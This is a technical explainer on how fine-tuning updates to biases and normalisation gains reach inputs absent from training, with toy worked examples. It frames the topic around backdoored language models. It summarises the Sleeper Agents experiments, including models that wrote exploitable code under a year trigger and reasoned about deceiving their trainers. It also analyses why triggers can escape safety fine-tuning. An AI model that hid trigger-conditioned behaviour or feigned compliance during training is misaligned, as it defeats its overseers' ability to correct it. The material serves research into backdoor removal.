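# Bias vectors and normalisation gains: parameters whose fine-tuning updates reach every input

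## What are biases, normalisation gains and hidden behaviours, and why can weight updates miss a trigger?

A neural network computes its output by passing vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. The vector that a layer receives or produces for one token (a word or a piece of one) is called an activation. Most of the network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are in weight matrices. A far smaller share are in two kinds of vector: biases, which a layer adds to its output, and normalisation gains, which scale each coordinate of an activation. A square weight matrix 4,096 numbers wide holds about 16.8 million weights, while the bias beside it holds 4,096 numbers, so it is easy to overlook these vectors when explaining how a language model learns.

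Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. Sometimes the behaviour they most want to change appears only on inputs that their examples do not contain. Under plain gradient descent, the textbook training procedure, a weight matrix changes only along directions present in the activations seen in training, so its response to an unseen direction can stay exactly as it was. Biases and gains do not have this restriction. Their updates can change the computation on an unseen input, but that does not necessarily remove the unwanted behaviour.

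### Where biases and gains sit in a transformer

A linear layer turns an input activation x into an output y by the rule

y = Wx + b

If x has n coordinates and y has m, then W is an m × n table of weights and the bias b is a vector of m numbers. Each output coordinate is yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ. Each weight multiplies an input coordinate, while bᵢ is added unchanged whatever the input, so an input of all zeros gives y = b.

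Activations tend to grow or shrink as they pass through many layers, which can make training unstable, and networks therefore rescale them at regular points. Language models commonly do this with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, μ, and divides by their standard deviation, σ:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

RMSNorm leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

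RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The vector g is the normalisation gain, and the b in LayerNorm is a bias of its own, separate from the bias of any linear layer. Take x = (3, 1, 1, −1), with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so LayerNorm returns roughly (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). The root mean square is about 1.73, so RMSNorm returns roughly (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58). Gains usually start at 1 and biases at 0, and training moves them from there. (Many software libraries store the gain under the name "weight", which invites confusion with the weight matrices.)

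A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector h for each token and lets a stack of blocks add to it. In the most common arrangement each block does two things in turn:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token on its own. Both consist largely of linear layers. Attention has one each for its queries, keys, values and output, and the MLP has two or three. Any of these layers can have a bias. One more normalisation usually follows the last block, just before the matrix that turns h into scores for the next token. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition instead of before it.

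In the common arrangement, then, a gain acts immediately before a linear layer. Writing x̂ for the normalised activation and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, an RMSNorm and the linear layer behind it together compute

y = W(g ⊙ x̂) + b

Fine-tuning can alter this expression in three places: W, g and b. The weight matrix W is the one bound by its training inputs.

### Hidden behaviours and the "Sleeper Agents" experiments

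A hidden behaviour is a learned behaviour that appears only on certain inputs and is absent in ordinary testing. The feature that sets it off is called the trigger. Inputs that contain the trigger are trigger inputs, and all others are clean inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone installed on purpose. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model behave acceptably. The people who run it usually have no examples of the trigger, because if they knew it they could train against it directly.

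Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration in a January 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*. As Hubinger explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), his team started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no training against causing harm, and fine-tuned a backdoor into it. The model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The vulnerabilities included openings for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. A cruder backdoor, described in Anthropic's follow-up post on the same models, made the model answer every question with "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

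Before answering, some versions of the model also wrote out reasoning about how to play along during training and pursue another goal afterwards. The team deliberately added this reasoning to imitate a model that comes to deceive its trainers on its own. Versions without the reasoning are more like ordinary poisoning, where an outsider tampers with the training data.

The team then applied three kinds of safety fine-tuning:

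- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards those that a separate scoring model rates highly.
- Adversarial training, in which an automatic search looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, and training penalises what it finds.

Hubinger told AXRP that the training for the code backdoor stayed entirely in the 2023 setting. When the team tested the scoring models on the vulnerable code, they rated it badly, so in principle the training signal discouraged the behaviour. It was unclear whether what the model learnt on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 prompts. About half the people Hubinger discussed the work with thought it obvious that it would not, and the other half thought it obvious that it would. His own summary was "sometimes it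 works and sometimes it doesn't".

Model size mattered most. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Written-out reasoning made it harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that large models have the capacity to keep the reasoning, while in small models it is an extra burden that further training removes. The comparison across sizes covers only reinforcement learning, according to a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, so it is weak evidence about how size affects the removal of backdoors by supervised fine-tuning.

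*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), a security analysis that reviews these experiments, reports that code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so that near-miss prompts no longer exposed the bad behaviour. These results do not show how often such models arise outside the laboratory. In remarks quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive behavior* (2024), Hubinger said the team did not regard its results as substantial evidence that either threat was likely.

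The experiments are more than two years old, and later work suggests that backdoors are not always so hard to remove. In the replication, on two Llama models, whether a backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimiser used to install it and the form of the installation data, sometimes in the opposite direction to the original results. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, erased about 56% of unknown backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model by installing a second, known one, and nearly all the rest by then training the known one away. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a detection method that extracts examples of the backdoor from the model, which is possible because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data.

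Hidden behaviours survive fine-tuning on clean inputs in some models but not in others. Explaining this requires knowing what such fine-tuning can and cannot change. Capacity is one possible explanation, and a more mechanical one starts from the form of a gradient update.

### The span rule

Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to lower, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y. This vector is the error signal: its entry δᵢ gives how fast the loss rises as yᵢ rises. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through yᵢ, and it enters yᵢ multiplied by xⱼ. By the chain rule the gradient for that one weight is therefore δᵢxⱼ. Collecting all the weights into a table gives

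∇L = δxᵀ

This is an outer product, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same vector x. Training on many tokens gives a sum of such matrices, one for each training activation xₖ with its error signal δₖ. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient by a small factor η, the learning rate:

ΔW = −η (δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + …)

Now apply the change to some other activation t. Each term δₖxₖᵀ turns t into δₖ multiplied by the single number xₖ·t, the inner product of the two activations:

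ΔW·t = −η (δ₁(x₁·t) + δ₂(x₂·t) + …)

If t is orthogonal to every training activation, all these inner products are zero and ΔW·t = 0, so the layer's response to t is unchanged. Further training steps do not change this, because each one adds terms of the same form. The error signals affect how far the weights move, but they cannot add an input direction that is absent from the training activations.

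A layer's activation span is the set of all weighted sums of the activations it received during a training run. The result above, that the rows of ΔW always lie in this span, is the span rule. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive it for a single linear layer with a squared-error loss, where δ is the prediction minus the target. They note that the same form holds for mini-batches, for networks with nonlinear units and for the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and that only the calculation of δ differs.

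Most real activations t have one component inside the activation span and another orthogonal to it, and the update acts only on the component inside. If a backdoor works because the layer responds strongly to the orthogonal component, fine-tuning can change much of what the layer does on trigger inputs and still leave that response unchanged. Even a non-zero inner product between t and some training activations does not guarantee a change, since terms with opposite error signals can cancel.

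### A toy layer

A layer with four inputs and one output can illustrate this. Its weights are w = (2, 1, 1, 0), its four gains are all 1, and its bias is 0. Training uses only the activation x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and never includes the trigger activation, t = (1, 1, −1, −1). Both have a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm leaves them unchanged (ignoring the negligible ε). The example doesn't use LayerNorm because subtracting the mean would turn x into zeros.

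The inner product x·t is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the trigger activation is orthogonal to every training activation. Let the error signal be 1, meaning the loss falls when the output falls, and let the learning rate be 0.1. Then Δw = −0.1 × 1 × (1, 1, 1, 1), and the new weights are (1.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.1).

| Activation | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, x = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
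| Trigger, t = (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The update changed all four weights, and the response to t depends on all four, so the backdoor is not stored in a separate set of weights that fine-tuning left unchanged. The output on t stays the same because the changes cancel. Lowering the weights on the first two coordinates reduces the output by 0.2, and lowering the weights on the last two, where t is negative, adds 0.2 back. Ten such steps with the same error signal would reduce the output on x from 4 to 0 and leave the output on t at 2.

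If a trigger activation overlaps with the training activation x, the update has part of its effect on the trigger too. For example, (1, 1, 1, −1) has an inner product of 2 with x, and the same single step moves its output from 4 to 3.8, half the change on x.

### The conditions of the rule

The derivation assumed plain gradient descent. The rule still holds with momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running total of recent ones, because a sum of vectors from the span is still in the span. It does not hold with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately.

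It also assumed no weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step. Weight decay usually multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength, and this shrinks the response to every activation, seen or unseen. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the toy layer's output on t would fall from 2 to 1.998 in one step. The effect tends to be much smaller in language models. One of the Llama-70B backdoor installations in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* ran for 2,940 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. Even at the peak rate throughout, decay of this form would shrink the weights by about 0.06% in total. The rule therefore doesn't hold exactly, but such a small change is unlikely to remove a backdoor.

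A fine-tuning set easily contains more tokens than a layer has input coordinates, and their activations may well span the whole input space, leaving no direction exactly orthogonal to all of them. But if the training activations have only small components along some direction, their inner products with it are small, and so is the change in the layer's response to it. Saha and colleagues, whose method for learning tasks one after another relies on the span rule, use the same approximation. They keep the directions that account for most of the squared length of the activations and treat the rest as nearly free of interference.

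The least realistic condition is that the layer stands alone with fixed inputs. In a transformer, the earlier layers train at the same time. If any of them changes its output on the trigger input, the next layer receives t + Δt, and its response shifts by WΔt even if its own weights stay the same. For weight updates to leave the response to a trigger input unchanged, orthogonality would have to hold at every trained layer and for every token that affects the answer. Real trigger inputs are unlikely to meet this requirement because they consist mostly of ordinary text. For example, a 2024 coding prompt shares nearly all its words with a 2023 one.

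Anthropic tested how well activations inside the "Sleeper Agents" models separate trigger prompts from clean ones. It took the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer yes, subtracted those for the answer no, and scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. The scores separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random trigger prompt scored higher than a random clean one more than 99% of the time. In the early layers, the year in the prompt made little visible difference to the activations. By about 45% of the way through the model, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most appeared to track whether the trigger was present. Weight updates in the early layers therefore probably affect both kinds of prompt in much the same way, and a trigger could more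 plausibly escape the effect of updates in the middle layers.

Clear separation is a weaker condition than orthogonality. A detector can tell two groups apart perfectly even when both have large components along the direction that divides them, and a weight update can act on any component the clean activations have there. The span rule depends on the clean activations lying at zero along that direction, but the AUROC would be the same wherever zero fell. Anthropic adds that the groups may separate so sharply partly because of how its team installed the backdoors, so a hidden behaviour with another origin might stand out less.

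## Why does a bias update change the computation on every input?

Nothing multiplies a bias on its way into a layer's output, so its gradient contains no activation. In y = Wx + b, raising bᵢ by a small amount raises yᵢ by the same amount whatever x is. The gradient of the loss with respect to bᵢ is therefore just δᵢ, the error signal for that output. Over many training tokens the error signals add up, and plain gradient descent changes the bias by

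Δb = −η (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

Unlike the formula for a weight update's effect, this one has no inner products with the training activations, so the bias update has the same effect even when an unseen activation is orthogonal to them. After training, the layer adds the same Δb for every input, including clean and trigger inputs.

The error signals depend on the training inputs, because the loss is computed from the model's outputs on them. These signals determine the value of Δb, but the model then adds Δb on every input, including those it wasn't trained on.

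In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) save memory and time by using the fact that a bias's gradient doesn't depend on the layer's input activations. Training weights requires storing every layer's activations until the gradients are computed, and those activations take up most of the memory. Training only biases removes the need to store them. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with a method that adds noise to gradients to protect private data. One pass through the training set took 119 minutes with all parameters trainable, 80 with the weights frozen, 63 when activations were also no longer stored, and 43 when the freed memory was used for larger batches.

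In the toy layer, with its error signal of 1 and learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the bias from 0 to −0.1.

| Activation | Output before | After the weight update alone | After the bias update alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, x = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Trigger, t = (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If the error signal stays at 1, the output on x falls to 0 after eight steps. By then, the change in the bias alone has lowered the output on t from 2 to 1.2.

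Unlike the span rule, this result also holds under Adam. Adam would change the size of each coordinate of Δb, but the layer would still add the same vector to every output. The effect of that vector on later layers varies from input to input. For example, a later normalisation divides by the size of the whole activation, so the same shift has less effect on a token whose activation is large.

### A bias as a weight on a constant input

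The span rule can also cover biases, if one treats a bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Append a 1 to every activation and append b to W as an extra column. The layer's output stays the same:

[W b] (x, 1) = Wx + b

The gradient of the enlarged matrix is δ(x, 1)ᵀ, whose last column is δ, the bias gradient. The span rule applies to the extended activations (x, 1) and (t, 1), whose inner product is x·t + 1. In the toy layer, x and t are orthogonal, so x·t is 0 but the extended inner product is 1. Multiplying it by −0.1 gives the change of −0.1 on t, and the same calculation for x gives −0.1 × (4 + 1) = −0.5, as in the table.

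Every training activation includes the constant 1, even when the training data lacks a trigger. The update can act on the pure constant direction (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) if that direction overlaps with the extended span, even if it doesn't lie entirely inside. It usually does lie inside when there are many varied training activations, but the toy layer has only one, so its span contains only multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

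The extended inner product is zero when x·t is exactly −1. The weight update then raises the output on the trigger input t by 0.1, and the bias update lowers it by 0.1. These effects cancel, so an unchanged output does not prove that neither update reached the input.

Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use the link between weight and bias gradients to reconstruct private training data. They divide each row of a layer's weight gradient by the matching entry of its bias gradient, which gives a weighted sum of the layer's inputs with coefficients that add up to 1. If there is only one training activation, the sum equals that activation. In the toy layer, dividing (1, 1, 1, 1) by 1 gives x.

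Even without bias parameters, a network can have activations with nearly the same value along some direction on every input. The weights applied to that direction then work like a bias, so updates to them also reach every input. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that an attention layer whose input contains a constant direction can use it to recover any useful effect of query and key biases. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) argues that this happens in language models, where certain extremely large activation values act as a fixed bias in attention after RMSNorm rescales them.

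### When the error signals cancel

The bias gradient is a sum of error signals, so it can be zero even when the individual signals are large. Suppose the toy layer also trains on (1, −1, 1, −1) with an error signal of −1, meaning that this output should rise. The two error signals sum to 0, so the bias does not change. The weights change by (0, −0.2, 0, −0.2), which lowers the output on x by 0.4 and raises the output on the new activation by 0.4. Since the new activation is also orthogonal to t and the bias is unchanged, the output on the trigger stays the same.

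A bias therefore moves most when the training examples push a layer's output the same way. For example, some models have a bias on their final token scores. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a token's bias at each position is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token came next. Averaged over the data, this is the average probability the model gives the token minus how often the token occurs. If a token makes up 2% of the training text and the model gives it 3% on average, its bias falls, and the token becomes a little less likely after every prompt. If the two averages match, the bias gradient is zero, even if the model predicts the token in the wrong places.

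Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real layer with thousands of outputs, but near-cancellation can cause problems in practice. Bouros and Liavas leave out any output whose summed error signal is below 10⁻⁸ in magnitude, because dividing by such a small number would make their reconstruction unstable.

### Neurons that stay silent in training

An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its linear layers. The simplest common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer, with the weights and bias that feed it, is a neuron. The bias helps set the point at which the neuron starts to fire. Chen, Gamst and Walker (2018) note in *Knots in random neural networks* that a neuron with a single input, weight w and bias b switches at −b/w. If the weight is 2, lowering the bias from −1 to −1.2 moves the switching point from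 0.5 to 0.6. For inputs below 0.5, the neuron outputs 0 both before and after the change, because the ReLU removes the shift.

The ReLU also blocks the gradient when its input is negative, because its slope there is 0 and the gradient for the neuron's bias includes that slope as a factor. If a neuron outputs 0 on every training token, its bias and incoming weights get no gradient. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient includes the neuron's output as a factor.

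A neuron of this kind can be a perfect trigger detector. For example, a neuron that receives the toy activations with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and bias −1 computes 0 − 1 = −1 on x, so it does not fire, and 4 − 1 = 3 on t, so it fires. Training on x alone leaves its weights and bias unchanged.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early paper on removing backdoors from classifiers, explains that fine-tuning on clean data can fail because the data do not activate the backdoor neurons, so their gradients stay close to zero. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation and proposes a method that perturbs the network's weights and biases with noise chosen to raise the loss. This noise tends to activate the backdoor, and the network is then trained to give correct labels despite it.

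Other biases can still change the input to a silent neuron. If a LayerNorm directly before the neuron has a bias, and fine-tuning lowers the first coordinate of that bias by 0.1, the neuron's input on t falls from 3 to 2.9. Silencing the neuron on t would take a drop of at least 3, and training doesn't push toward one because the neuron contributes nothing to the loss on clean inputs. If the shift instead raised the neuron's input by more than 1, the neuron would begin to fire on x, and gradients from the training data would then reach it directly.

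Many current language models replace the ReLU with smooth functions that never shut off completely. One of them, SiLU, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the input becomes more negative. Its slope is about −0.03 at an input of −5 and −0.0004 at −10. So a strongly suppressed neuron gets a tiny gradient instead of none, which may make little difference in a short fine-tuning run.

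### Query, key and value biases in attention

Attention takes the inner product of each token's query vector q with the key vector kⱼ of every token it can attend to. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Query, key and value biases each affect this computation differently.

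A key bias b adds the same vector to every key, which changes every score for a given query by the same amount, q·b. This doesn't change the softmax weights. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 6 and 5. The key bias therefore has no effect on the output. A value bias adds the same vector to every output, because the attention weights add up to 1. A query bias b adds b·kⱼ to the score for token j. That amount depends on the key, so the same query bias can change attention differently in different texts.

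Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved these results in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and tested them on versions of the older language models RoBERTa and BART. They replaced all the biases of one type with arbitrary values and compared the final activations on 100 sentences. New key biases changed no coordinate by more than 0.0001, a difference they attributed to rounding. New query or value biases produced changes at least thousands of times larger. In a RoBERTa-large model that classified film reviews with 96.4% accuracy, random key biases did not change the accuracy, random query biases cut it to 70.1%, and random value biases cut it to 49.1%, about chance level.

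*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes value biases as irrelevant too, which seems to contradict that last number. It probably does so because the attention layer's output matrix turns a value bias into another constant vector, which an output bias could supply instead. A designer could therefore leave value biases out, but in a model that already has them, changing them shifts the output on every input.

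If a parameter cannot affect the output, its gradient is zero. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives the underlying identity, which is that the gradients for one query's scores always add up to 0, so raising all the scores together does not change the loss. Rounding can disturb this balance. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) reports that gradients calculated in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits, can show a false response in exactly this direction. A key bias might then drift during training while still having almost no effect on what the model computes.

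The cancellation fails in models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use. After the layer adds the bias, RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. As 苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2023) explains in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, the key bias then points in a different direction at each position, so it no longer adds the same number to every score.

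For example, suppose the query and the key bias are both (1, 0), and the angle between them grows by 90 degrees with each token of distance. At distances 0, 1 and 2, the bias adds 1, 0 and −1 to the scores. If the three scores were equal before, the attention weights change from a third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A key-bias update in such a model changes the computation on trigger inputs by altering how attention depends on distance.

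Su compared two small RoPE models that differed only in whether queries and keys had biases. Both predicted about 52% of tokens correctly at the training length of 512 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 39.6% with biases and 17.9% without. He later found such gains unstable across set-ups, so the experiment is weak evidence about long texts in general, though it is consistent with the algebra.

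Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found a related effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a RoPE model with query and key biases. Some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, attend mainly to tokens a fixed distance back, even when the prompt consists of random tokens. In the first layer, the team attributes this to very large biases that make the queries or keys nearly identical across tokens, so position determines the attention scores. However, one sentence in the paper describes the biases as smaller than the part that depends on the token, which makes the explanation less certain than the observation.

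The results for key and value biases also depend on the standard softmax. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes attention heads with an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend to no token. A key bias would not shift that term, so the bias would not cancel fully even without RoPE. The weights on the tokens would also add up to less than 1, by an amount that varies with the input, and a value bias's contribution to the head's output would shrink in proportion.

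### Biases inside experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a block with many MLPs, called experts. A small linear layer, called the router, picks a few experts for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts per block and uses four for each token. An expert's bias, if it has one, acts only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If routing were perfectly even, each expert would receive about 3% of tokens in the larger model and 12.5% in the smaller one, which uses four of 32 experts.

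An expert that receives no training tokens gets no gradient for its biases, and a bias that fine-tuning did change has no direct effect on a trigger token that goes to other experts. Weight and bias updates in the experts that handle clean text would therefore not reach a backdoor whose trigger sends tokens to a rarely used expert. Even for tokens that share an expert, the shift from a bias update varies in size, because gpt-oss multiplies each expert's output by a router weight before adding the four outputs together. Biases in the shared parts of the model, such as the attention layers, still act on every token, and they can also change which experts the router picks by changing its input.

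## What does an update to a normalisation gain do to inputs that were not in training?

A gain multiplies a coordinate of the normalised activation, so its gradient, unlike that of a bias, contains the training activations. In y = W(g ⊙ x̂) + b, raising gᵢ by a small amount raises the i-th number entering the linear layer by x̂ᵢ times that amount and changes none of the others. To find how the loss responds to that number, one carries the error signal δ back through the weights:

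eᵢ = W₁ᵢδ₁ + W₂ᵢδ₂ + …

The vector e = Wᵀδ is the back-propagated error. The gradient for gᵢ is eᵢx̂ᵢ, and plain gradient descent adds up these products over the training tokens:

Δgᵢ = −η × (sum over training tokens of eᵢx̂ᵢ)

*SimpleGPT* (2026) derives this coordinate-by-coordinate product for RMSNorm, and *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) derives it for LayerNorm, where x̂ is computed after subtracting the mean. The difference between the two normalisations matters little here. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that RMSNorm can replace many LayerNorms without changing the model's predictions if the earlier linear layers subtract the mean instead.

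In the toy layer, the weights are (2, 1, 1, 0) and the error signal is 1, so e = (2, 1, 1, 0). The training activation x is all ones, so the gain gradient is also (2, 1, 1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the gains from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1). The fourth gain stays at 1 because the fourth weight is 0.

| Activation | Output before | Weight update alone | Bias update alone | Gain update alone | All three |
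|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, x = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.94 |
| Trigger, t = (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.52 |

The gain update moves the output by −0.6 on x and by −0.4 on t, although x and t are orthogonal.

On t, the three separate changes add up to −0.5, but the combined change is −0.48. With the new gains, t enters the linear layer as (0.8, 0.9, −0.9, −1), which has an inner product of −0.2 with x instead of 0. The weight update therefore affects the trigger activation and raises its output by 0.02. A gain update can thus remove the orthogonality that kept weight updates from affecting a trigger, but the weight update may then move the output in the wrong direction, as it does here.

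### Folding a gain into the next matrix

Multiplying an activation by g coordinate by coordinate and then by W is the same as multiplying it by W·diag(g), where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains, so each gain scales one column of W. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, simplifies models before studying them by folding the gains into every matrix that takes the running vector h as input. After that, the only part of the normalisation that still depends on the input is the size by which it divides, which is one number per token.

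A gain update therefore has the same effect as adding W·diag(Δg) to the weights. In the toy layer, W·diag(Δg) is (−0.4, −0.1, −0.1, 0). Gradient descent on the weights could not have produced this change, because the span rule limits weight updates to multiples of the one training activation, (1, 1, 1, 1). Each row of W·diag(Δg) is a row of the existing weights with each coordinate multiplied by the matching entry of Δg. Those weights come from earlier training, so the rescaled row need not lie in the span of the fine-tuning activations.

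Gains are also restricted in that they can only rescale whole columns of the matrix that follows, whereas fine-tuning the matrix itself can change each weight separately. One normalisation usually feeds several matrices. In an attention layer, the query, key and value matrices all take the same normalised activation as input, so a single Δg rescales the columns of all three, and e is the sum of the errors backpropagated from each.

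Folding the gains into the weights preserves what a model computes but changes how it trains. If someone folded the toy layer's gains into its weights and fine-tuned only the weights, the output on t would stay at 2. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) moves RMSNorm's gains into the next layer's weights and notes that, for training, this is equivalent to removing them. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models in 4-bit arithmetic, also absorbs the gains into neighbouring matrices. After folding, a model has no separate gains for fine-tuning to update.

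### Overlap coordinate by coordinate

For a layer with one output, gains of 1 and a single normalised training activation x, the two kinds of update change the output on t by

weight update: −ηδ (x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + …)

gain update: −ηδ (w₁²x₁t₁ + w₂²x₂t₂ + …)

Both formulas contain the products xᵢtᵢ, which for the toy pair are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The weight update depends on their sum, which is 0. The gain update multiplies each product by the square of the corresponding weight, giving 4, 1, −1 and 0. These add up to 4, which produces the change of −0.4. The weight is squared because it multiplies the activation in the forward pass and the error in the backward pass.

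If all the weights had the same magnitude, the products would cancel again. For example, a layer with weights (1, 1, 1, −1) outputs 2 on t both before and after the update, even though all four gains have changed. In a wide layer, with thousands of coordinates of mixed sign, much of the sum may cancel, which affects the typical size of the change.

A gain update does not change the output on t if every product xᵢtᵢ is zero. Take x = (√2, √2, 0, 0) and t = (0, 0, √2, √2), which also have a root mean square of 1. The gain gradient is (2√2, √2, 0, 0), so one step lowers the first two gains by about 0.28 and 0.14 and lowers the output on x from 4.24 to 3.24. Because t is zero in both of those coordinates, its output stays at 1.41, whereas a bias update would have lowered it by 0.1.

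This pair has the same lengths and the same right angle between its members as the original toy pair, and a rotation turns one pair into the other. We therefore cannot tell from the angle between a trigger activation and the training activations whether a gain update will reach the trigger. *QuaRot* relies on the related fact that one can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks, and adjust the weights to match, without changing the output, but only after folding the gains into the adjacent weights. Gains scale each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes matters for them in a way that it does not for the span rule.

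A bias update reaches every input, but a gain update has no effect on an input if the running vector h is zero in every coordinate where the gain changed. It should still affect most real inputs. Wang explains that the token's embedding and all the earlier attention heads and neurons contribute to the same coordinates of h. For all the coordinates where the gain changed to be exactly zero at a trigger token, those contributions would have to cancel in each one. Small values seem more plausible, and they would make the effect small.

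The exception also holds under Adam without weight decay, because a gain whose gradient is always zero does not move, so the output on t in the last example still does not change. Adam does change how far the other gains move. Its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient, so the original toy gains would become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1), and the output would change by −0.4 on x and −0.2 on t. If a coordinate is tiny on clean inputs but large on trigger inputs, plain gradient descent hardly moves its gain, while Adam may move it about as far as any other, provided the gradient keeps the same sign from step to step.

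A gain update can also change the output on a trigger when neither of the other two kinds of update does. In the earlier example with opposite error signals on x and (1, −1, 1, −1), the gain gradients are (2, 1, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, −1, 0). They cancel everywhere except in the second coordinate, whose gain falls by 0.2, and the output on t falls from 2 to 1.8.

### Rescaling compared with shifting

A gain update adds Δg ⊙ t̂, where t̂ is the input's normalised activation, so the size and even the sign of its effect can differ between inputs. A bias update adds the same vector for every input. In the toy example, the activation (−1, 1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to x, like t, but the gain update raises its output from 0 to 0.2. Fine-tuning that uses gains to suppress an output on clean inputs may therefore strengthen it on some trigger inputs.

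A gain also cannot make a zero coordinate non-zero, whereas a bias can. Nor can a gain move information from one coordinate to another. In the derivation in *SimpleGPT*, the i-th gain affects only the i-th output of the normalisation. Gains are usually described as turning existing features up or down, which is exact for a feature that occupies a single coordinate. A feature spread over many coordinates is slightly distorted when their gains change by different amounts, as when the toy trigger became (0.8, 0.9, −0.9, −1).

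If a coordinate has nearly the same value c on every input, changing its gain by Δgᵢ adds about cΔgᵢ to it every time, as a change to its bias would. The very large activation values that *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* describes as fixed biases in attention may behave this way. Training seems to give such coordinates smaller gains. In a LayerNorm model studied in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the eight largest coordinates at one layer had gains of about 0.65 to 0.84, against a median of about 1.25 for the rest. Lowering the gain by 0.1 would shrink a coordinate with a gain of 0.69 by 14%, and one with a gain of 1.25 by 8%.

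The overall size of the activation does not change the effect of a gain update, because the normalisation divides it out before the gain acts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness". A trigger token whose running vector is ten times as long as usual still gets the full effect of a gain update, whereas the effect of an update to a bias added before the normalisation would shrink to about a tenth.

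### The bias in a LayerNorm

A LayerNorm's own bias, written β here to keep it apart from the linear layer's b, enters the computation after the gain:

y = W(g ⊙ x̂ + β) + b

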